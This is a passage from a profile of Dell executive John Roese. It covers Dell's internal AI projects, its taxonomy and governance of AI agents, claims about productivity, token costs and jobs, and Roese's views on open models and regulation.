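The best-documented product of this process is Next Best Action, an assistant for Dell's technical support staff. When a customer reports a fault, the assistant searches the company's support data and recommends the next troubleshooting step, while the employee stays in charge of the conversation. Kell reported that it had cut the time to close a case by 10 percent, and The Stack reported around 10,000 users in late 2024.

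The idea likely passed because it belongs to services, one of the four priority areas, and Dell can measure how long cases take before and after adopting it. Shorter cases reduce costs, and a wrong suggestion does limited harm because a trained person sees it first.

The saving would equal the time of about 1,000 people at most, assuming all 10,000 users spent their whole day on cases and each case took 10 percent less work. Support staff do other things too, and "time to close a case" may include days spent waiting for a customer or a spare part. Neither article says how Dell measured the change or whether it compared the users with colleagues who lacked the tool. The Stack credits the rollout to Roese's leadership, but the system had 10,000 users only months after his appointment, so it probably began under Boudreau, who said in May 2024 that the first four large projects were already showing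 results.

### How many projects?

Roese often tells customers how Dell cut its long list of ideas to a short one. The starting number stays about the same each time he tells the story, but the final number varies. He gave his first version at the May 2024 conference, while Boudreau still held the post, and ITPro reported it in *The big obstacle isn't anything technical*. Later versions appear in *Dell’s CTO and chief AI officer has one foot in the present*, from the venture capital firm Boldstart's publication FastForward, and in the SuperDataScience podcast's *SDS 953* (2025).

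| Date of account | Speaker and source | Starting number | Reduced to |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Boudreau, CRN | 800 | 36 uses in four areas |
| May 2024 | Roese, ITPro | 800 | about 16 |
| Later in 2024 | Roese, ITPro | 800 | 360, then four areas |
| January 2025 | Kell | 800 | 132, then 8 priority projects |
| After May 2025 | Roese, FastForward | 700 to 900 | close to 30 in use at scale |
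| December 2025 | Roese, SuperDataScience | not given | probably fewer than 30 deployed |

Boudreau said he made the first cut himself, telling the teams behind about 200 projects to stop and striking off another 200 ideas that nobody had really begun. That left about 400, close to the 360 in Roese's later account. Boudreau sent the remaining lower-priority ideas to the business units to rank, so that the units would have to disappoint their own people. The 30 projects of 2025 may be the eight from January plus later additions.

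The figures of 36 and 16 are harder to reconcile because both come from the same week. The speakers may have been counting different things, such as separate uses and whole projects. In every version, Dell dropped the great majority of its ideas. In May 2024, Roese said "we" had cut the list to 16, but in April 2025 ITPro wrote that Roese himself had to do it. According to Boudreau, the largest cut happened before Roese had the job.

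### From research to agents

As CTO, Roese had an applied research team that knew how to build software. His clearest personal decision as Chief AI Officer was to move the whole team into his AI organisation to make AI tools for Dell. The company then had almost no research group until he built a new one. He told FastForward that Dell could only understand the technology by having people work with it directly. He had also defended the loss of a central research group at Nortel in 2008.

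The team's first agent did research, since that was the work its members knew. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to work through a series of steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. This one combined a technical agent, which looked for recent scientific work, with an editorial agent, which turned the findings into a report. Its first subject was privacy on "AI PCs", personal computers with chips for running AI models. The system gathered and organised material, checked it, debated its accuracy and wrote it up, while people adjusted the instructions and reviewed the result. FastForward reports that this reduced the work by 70 percent. The figure seems to describe one kind of report, and the article doesn't compare its quality with that of a report written by people.

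Roese has since given a stricter definition of an agent, because he thinks many companies use the word for ordinary chatbots. In ITPro's *‘There’s been tremendous agent washing’*, Dell lists four components:

1. A large language model interprets the goal and reasons about how to reach it.
2. A knowledge graph, a store of facts and the links between them, holds specialist information and a memory of what the agent has learned.
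3. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard, lets the agent read outside data and operate other software.
4. A second kind of protocol lets agents pass messages and tasks to one another.

MCP is the riskiest part of an agent because it lets the agent act. Roese told SuperDataScience that it was too new to have the security a large company needs, so Dell runs all its MCP servers in one controlled environment. In Dell's *Agentic AI in the Real World*, he said the company also gives agents identities and common rules, and monitors what they do. He compared using an agent without such checks to giving work to a stranger on the street.

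Dell uses "hygiene agents" to clean up its customer records, work it would not pay people to do. Other agents follow a team's messages and keep a shared project on course. Dell examined 6,400 of its jobs to decide what else to hand over to agents, and sorted the work in each into five types: productivity, hygiene, coordination, expert work and work that depends on a human element. Jackson (2026), in *AI will fade, says Dell Technologies' ephemeral Chief AI Officer*, reports that every job contained something an agent could probably do, but that no single agent could replace a whole job. Roese estimated that the sorting was about 80 percent accurate.

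Dell writes skill files so that agents work the way the company does. In *AI operating model*, Faye (2026) describes them as plain text in Markdown, a simple format for headings and lists. For instance, an expert helps write down how Dell prices a deal, and an agent reads the file before pricing one. The agent then follows Dell's rules instead of its general training. Rivals can use the same models, so Roese sees the private text as the advantage. That advantage depends on keeping the files private, since text files are easy to copy.

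It is unclear how long Dell has used autonomous agents, because published figures conflict. SiliconANGLE's *From POC purgatory to payoff* (2025) said more than a year and a half in December 2025. If that was right, the total was well over two years by October 2026. But *Autonomous agents are redefining work and jobs* (Albertson, 2026) said close to two years in June 2026, Faye repeated that figure in October, and *AI operational readiness* (Gayton, 2026) said "nearly two years" in November.

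Roese also told SuperDataScience at the end of December 2025 that Dell's first fully autonomous uses, such as preparing a price quote or solving a complex support problem, had yet to "come live". Most likely, the longer figures include experiments such as the research agent, and Dell assigned substantial business processes to agents only in 2026.

### Results and the evidence for them

Dell calls itself "customer zero" because it tries its AI products and methods on its own business before customers do. Boudreau was using the phrase before Roese took over. This gives Roese practical experience that many sellers lack, but it also makes Dell's internal successes sales material. Much of the coverage also has a commercial tie. SiliconANGLE disclosed that its video studio was a paid media partner for Dell's 2025 conference, though it said that sponsors had no editorial control. Dell's AI business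 with Nvidia sponsored Roese's earlier appearance on the SuperDataScience podcast, *SDS 887*.

The faster support cases, the 70 percent saving and the engineers' higher productivity are all Dell's own claims. Roese also told SuperDataScience that the deployed projects return between 10 and 30 times their cost, but he did not give the calculation, and Dell presumably pays less for its own servers than a customer would. His largest claim, made on Dell's podcast, is that agents bring a hundredfold improvement in programming "in some cases", whereas the first coding assistants made engineers 20 or 30 percent more efficient. He did not specify what had improved a hundredfold.

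In May 2026, Roese said that Dell's largest internal AI workload served 40,000 people with only 16 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, according to Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI is driving rethink of enterprise architecture and tokenomics*. The figure is useful to buyers and, although it also comes from Dell, goes against the company's interest in selling more hardware.

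Roese cites Dell's results for the fiscal year that ended in early 2025 as company-wide evidence. Revenue grew while "absolute cost" fell by 4 percent, which he said had never happened in Dell's 41 years. He presumably meant operating expenses, because a company that sells more servers has to buy more parts. He credited changes in people and processes as well as technology.

Both halves of the result have simpler explanations than Dell's internal use of AI, though that may have contributed. The Stack reported that Dell's revenue from servers and networking had risen by 80 percent in a single quarter of 2024, as other companies bought equipment for their own AI. On the cost side, ITPro reported that Dell's staff had shrunk by 10 percent in a year. AI tools may have helped Dell manage with fewer people, but the accounts can't show how much.

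### The case for the job, and its end

Roese advises other companies to appoint a Chief AI Officer for the same reasons Dell did. He argues that business units left to themselves duplicate each other's work, and that someone has to enforce choices that other executives dislike. Peter Marrs, Dell's president for the Asia-Pacific region, told TechRepublic about a customer with more than 300 AI projects running at once. Roese told The Stack that customers with a senior executive in charge made "much faster progress" than those without one.

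He has met hundreds of customers, so his observation deserves some weight, but companies that create such a post probably also spend the most on AI and might have moved faster anyway. Tim Crawford, founder of the research firm AVOA, is more doubtful. He compared the role to that of chief digital officer, which many companies created in a hurry a decade earlier with mixed results, as IBM reported. Many of the people interviewed for ITPro's *Are chief AI officers here to stay?* cared less about the title than about who was best suited to the work. By August 2026, Roese had come close to that view. He told Jackson that a chief digital officer or chief information officer could do the work, as long as the company named one senior person.

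He doesn't expect to keep the title. "This job is time-bounded," he told SiliconANGLE in May 2025, and he thought a company would need "several more years" to complete the change. In August 2026, he told Jackson that a Chief AI Officer would eventually make about as much sense as a "Chief Internet Officer". He hoped companies could do without the post by 2028 or 2029.

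## Roese's public views on AI

Roese talks about AI mostly to business customers and to reporters at technology events, many of which are Dell's own. Much of the coverage comes from theCUBE, SiliconANGLE's video studio. Dell sponsored his May 2024 segment there, according to SiliconANGLE's *Quantum and intelligent agents* (2024), and theCUBE was again a paid media partner for Dell's conference in 2026. The interviews are friendly, and he usually speaks as both an engineer and a seller.

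### Three markets

In late 2024, Roese told The Stack that AI is three markets. He described the first, training very large models, as "creating gods". The companies in this market are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be about as capable as people at most tasks, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be far more capable. He said they were competing for the future of search advertising and social networking.

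The second market, "classical AI", brings intelligence into physical infrastructure. For example, a computer vision system might interpret images and pass the result to a generative model to summarise. Dell had long sold equipment for such work, and Roese said generative AI was making the market grow quickly.

Enterprise AI, the third, is the use of AI to make the most important parts of a company's own business more productive. Roese called this definition "quite boring, but accurate". He expected the market to become very large after a slow start, and 2025 to be the first year companies had everything they needed.

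He uses the division to reassure executives. A company that reads about xAI building a cluster of 100,000 machines may conclude that it can't do the same. Roese agrees, but says the company isn't in that market. He said the industry had done "a huge disservice by confusing people about things like AGI and ASI", which made AI seem too complex to attempt.

Roese is right that a company can shorten its support calls without training a model. He complained about the effect on buyers and did not say whether or when anyone would build AGI. But the markets are less separate than he suggests, because companies in the third market use models from the first. By 2026, he was recommending the most advanced models for the hardest business tasks.

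Dell also profits from the "gods", the companies that train these models. Roese said it was earning "multiple billions of dollars a quarter" by building clusters for them. Dell therefore gains if they keep building, and also if ordinary companies stop comparing themselves with them and buy smaller systems.

In these interviews and talks, Roese does not discuss catastrophic risk from AI, aligning advanced systems with human values, or slowing AI development.

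### What counts as an agent

Roese complains about "agent washing", the practice of selling ordinary chatbots as agents. "Everybody is calling everything they do an agent which is not true," he told ITPro. He counts software as an agent only if it has all four components on Dell's list, from a language model to a way of working with other agents. A chatbot finds information that a company already has, while an agent does work. In Dell's *Exploring the Future of Agentic AI*, he says a person can give an agent a mission and leave it to figure out the steps. People then move from being "in the loop" for every decision to supervising "on the loop".

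The test gives a buyer something to ask a salesman about. It checks what the software contains, though, and says little about how well the software works. Dell's own use of the word is also looser than the test suggests. In June 2026, according to theCUBE's *John Roese, Dell Technologies*, he described how his staff had plotted every agent they had built by the complexity of its work and its freedom to reason. The agents fell into four groups:

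| Type of agent | Complexity of work | Autonomy | Roese's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Low | Low | Book travel, summarise a document |
| Hygiene | Low | High | Clean up customer records |
| Coordination | High | Low | Make sure a factory builds a product correctly |
| Expert | High | High | Prepare a price quote, develop software |

Roese told ITPro that agents "are autonomous systems", but two of these four types have little autonomy. If a rival sold a rule-based document summariser as an agent, he might well call it agent washing.

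The grouping is useful because it lets Dell reuse designs. Once Dell had built a hygiene agent for customer records, it could apply the same design to other data, such as its inventory of IT equipment. Roese said the first agent of a type is hard to build and the next thousand are mostly repetition.

### Agents as managers

Roese said that Dell's coordination agents, which follow a team's messages to keep a project on course, counter "human entropy", by which he meant that large processes depend on people's goodwill to work well together. His claim was narrower than ITPro's headline, which was that agents "could end up managing humans". Dell already used the coordination agents in production and was exploring their use in handing over a customer from one salesperson to the next.

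He has since played down the comparison with managers. According to the show notes for Lopez Research's *Four Types of AI Agents With Dell's John Roese* (2026), coordination agents "aren't agentic bosses". In June 2026, he told theCUBE that most agents no more belong in a company's organisation chart than a word processor does. He made an exception for "concierge" agents, which stand between people and all the other agents. This was a change from May 2024, when he spoke of building "a virtual IT ops person, a virtual marketing person".

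The word processor comparison goes too far the other way, because no word processor follows a team's conversations around the clock and steps in when someone falls behind. Doing those things is part of a manager's work, even if people still decide hiring, pay and goals.

### Identity and control

Roese wants companies to give every agent a digital identity, set clear limits on what it may do, and run it in a controlled environment, according to TechTarget's *Dell exec*. He said on Dell's podcast that the company's identities and rules for agents cover several platforms, including some outside its own systems. Identity shows which agent is acting, and authorisation determines which data and tools it can use. The network login that Roese helped propose in 1999 did much the same for people and their laptops.

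He also thinks common rules can replace some of the case-by-case review by lawyers and security staff. Dell planned to give trained developers on approved platforms "a lot more latitude to move a lot faster". IBM researcher Kush Varshney agreed that standardisation reduces risk, but told TechTarget that organisations still need controls inside the agents and around them.

Giving an agent an identity and permissions can limit the damage it does and leave a record of it, but the agent can still make a bad decision with data it is allowed to use. Roese's remedy is to have agents follow Dell's written procedures "rather than letting them invent", which he says makes them more predictable.

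### Is autonomous AI commercially real?

In SiliconANGLE's *Stop bolting AI onto brownfield and start treating legacy as a feeder*, an article from Dell's May 2026 conference, the reporter wrote that fully autonomous AI "has crossed the threshold from concept to commercial reality". Roese himself said the idea of autonomous systems was "now very real". On Dell's podcast, he used the more modest term "tactical autonomy", in which people still set the goal and check the result, while agents do most of the work in between with little oversight.

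Evidence from other companies is less encouraging. ITPro reported in 2026 that three-quarters of companies had been forced to pause or halt deployments of AI agents in customer service. This suggests that many companies deployed agents before they could rely on them, but it doesn't measure how capable the agents were, because companies also stop projects over cost or security. Dell reports success in customer service, but with an assistant that leaves an employee in charge of the conversation.

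Roese's own account of his customers is closer to this than the headline is. He estimated on the podcast that in about a third of his conversations, customers could show that AI was starting to make a difference. He told theCUBE that expert agents remained "really hard to build" because they need very accurate knowledge graphs and usually consist of several agents working together. In 2025, he had predicted that agents would be in use throughout major enterprises by the end of that year, according to CRN's *Agentic AI Is A Storage Win For Partners*. By his own later estimate, that was too optimistic. The May 2026 claim holds for some companies, including Dell, that run autonomous agents in their business, but not for most companies.

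### Jobs

Roese argues that AI agents take over work, not jobs. He defines a job as a container for several kinds of work that one person does. He told Faye that a company that adopts agents is "redistributing work between people and machines".

His evidence is Dell's study of 6,400 jobs. Dell gave a set of AI agents the job descriptions and its definitions of the four types of agent work, and asked them to estimate how much of each type every job contained. Some work, such as empathy and personal relationships, fitted none of the four, so Dell added a fifth type, the "human element". Every job contained at least three types. Roese told Jackson that even for the pilots of Dell's private jets, expert work made up only 38 percent of the job.

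Roese acknowledged that this was research, and only about three months old in June 2026. Job descriptions record what an employer expects, which can differ a good deal from what people actually do. The study also relied on AI agents to judge which work AI agents can do.

A bigger problem with Roese's argument is that even if no single agent can replace a whole job, the same number of people won't necessarily keep theirs. He gave theCUBE the example of jobs that lose 70 percent of their work. If ten people hold such a job and the total work stays the same, three of them could do what remains. Roese accepts that the number of workers can change, since he said a company may need "fewer" or "more" people once it has redefined a job.

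Roese has given examples of AI both increasing and reducing the need for workers. Dell's salespeople used to spend 40 percent of their time preparing to meet customers. AI has cut that considerably, and Dell has hired more salespeople while needing fewer people behind the scenes. But he also said on Dell's podcast that a small programming team with agents can outperform "a gigantic team".

Roese expresses the most sympathy for young people. He told Jackson they were "incredibly nervous" because people kept telling them there would be no jobs. He blamed "extreme" descriptions of AI's effects that were "not based on anything real", and said all jobs change, as they always have. He advised young people to find a mentor with deep expertise and to develop interpersonal skills as fast as possible.

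The phrase "not based on anything real" is too strong, because two months earlier Roese had told theCUBE that every job in the world would change and that agents would probably take over more expert work as they improved. By his own account, then, interpersonal skills are safer to rely on than expertise. He also didn't explain how beginners will become experts if agents do the routine work from which beginners usually learn. He came closest in 2024, when he told The Stack that coding assistants let entry-level staff reach an intermediate level "almost instantaneously". That helps the beginners a company hires, but it could also lead the company to hire fewer.

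### Models and where to run them

Roese recommends a mixture of frontier models and open models. Dell's emphasis on its own knowledge "doesn't mean you can't use frontier models and open models," he said at a New York event in October 2026, as Gayton reported. Frontier models are the most capable available, and companies mostly rent them from the developers. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so a company can run one on-premises, meaning on computers in its own facilities, instead of in a public cloud.

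His main argument is about cost. AI models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outside providers usually charge by the token. Roese said on Dell's podcast that one very active agent might use 30 million tokens in a day, while others use a few hundred. A token from an open model in a data center might cost a thousandth as much as one from an outside service. He would therefore use cheap models for minor tasks and the most advanced model available for work such as specifying a new product.

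Roese gave theCUBE the example of a hygiene agent that might solve a problem worth 50 cents but use tokens costing $12 through an outside service. Dell instead runs such agents at night and on weekends on GPUs that would otherwise be idle, and he counted that capacity as free.

It is free only to a company that has already bought the GPUs for something else, and even that company pays for the electricity. A company that buys servers for its agents must also count the purchase price, staff and idle time. The thousandfold difference is also between the cheapest source of tokens and one of the worst, which he called "some random API". ITPro nevertheless wrote in 2026 that Dell's executives "may have a point" about cheaper agents on-premises. Matching the model to the value of the task is sound advice whatever the exact prices.

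Roese also warns against depending on one supplier, because a company with no alternative can only try to negotiate a better contract. Dell has five ways of paying for tokens, three of them at a fixed cost. He said this protected him from becoming the person with "the $500 million surprise bill".

Roese thinks a company's lasting advantage is its own knowledge, whichever models it uses. Dell keeps its knowledge in skill files and knowledge graphs. He told SiliconANGLE that an agent with access to both a language model and an accurate knowledge graph "behaves better" and does work that is more relevant to the business. He has not been entirely consistent about this. In the talk that TechTarget covered, he said the "only real sustainable source of differentiation" in software was speed of execution. He called knowing what to do a "huge asset", but said a company that couldn't act on it quickly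 would mostly lose.

### Dell's interest and the Chinese models

Dell sells the servers on which companies run models on-premises, so Roese's advice suits his employer. The company promotes open models for its PowerEdge XE9780 server as a way to lower costs and gain more control over data. But it does not depend on open models. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* describes plans to explore connecting OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to Dell's AI systems, and to bring software from the data company Palantir on-premises. Dell can be neutral about which model a customer chooses, but it benefits when the model runs on its servers, so Roese's cost comparisons of where to run models need the most checking.

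Many of the open models that Dell offers are Chinese. In August 2026, the company added Qwen3.8 Flash Next and GLM 5.3 Flash to its catalogue of models for its own machines, according to Dell Enterprise Hub (2026). It added two models from the Chinese electronics maker Xiaomi in September and a new one from the American company Nvidia in October.

A company that runs a Chinese model on its own isolated machines need not send any data to the developer, which is a clear security advantage. The model may still have flaws or biases that the developer trained into it. A company that followed Roese's advice to keep several sources of supply could more easily replace a model it had to give up. In these interviews, he does not say whether a model's country of origin should matter.

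### Government and regulation

Roese's earliest reported remarks on AI policy are from autumn 2023, shortly before President Biden's executive order on AI. He told a Dell event in Washington that policy should "increase transparency and trust" between AI systems and the people who use them, according to MeriTalk. He compared disclosure to the food labels that supermarket shoppers have learned to expect. Trust would then depend more on whether a provider followed agreed conventions than on who the provider was. He did not say what an AI label should list or who would check it.

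By March 2025, he was encouraging the government to use AI. During a visit to Washington, he told Axios (2025) that federal adoption would soon speed up, partly because businesses had shown that it could work. He said no agency wants to be the first to adopt a risky technology, so his message was "Come on in — you're not the first to move." He offered to show officials "with confidence" that adoption was "actually achievable".

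This was a reasonable answer to the fear of going first, but a tool that works in business may not suit government. A wrong answer about a person's benefits or legal status can do more harm than a poor suggestion to a support technician. Dell also sells to governments, so Roese was talking to potential customers. He later represented the company at the first meeting of the White House AI Education Task Force, according to Dell's *From Policy to Outcomes*.

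At Dell's conference in May 2026, Roese was more skeptical of regulation. Lao Dong's *Infrastructure and computing capabilities will be the key to the AI era* reports that he said AI changes so fast that many rules are obsolete as soon as they take effect. As an example, he cited Europe's original AI rules, which he said predated retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). He wanted countries to plan for the long term and not try to control each model or technique.

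RAG is a weak example. Researchers published it in 2020, before the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, though few businesses used it until after ChatGPT. The Act also deals mainly with the uses of AI and their risks, so a new way of retrieving documents does not make most of it obsolete. Roese's general point is better, because a rule that names a particular technique can become outdated quickly. A disclosure rule like the food-style label he proposed in 2023 would largely avoid that problem.
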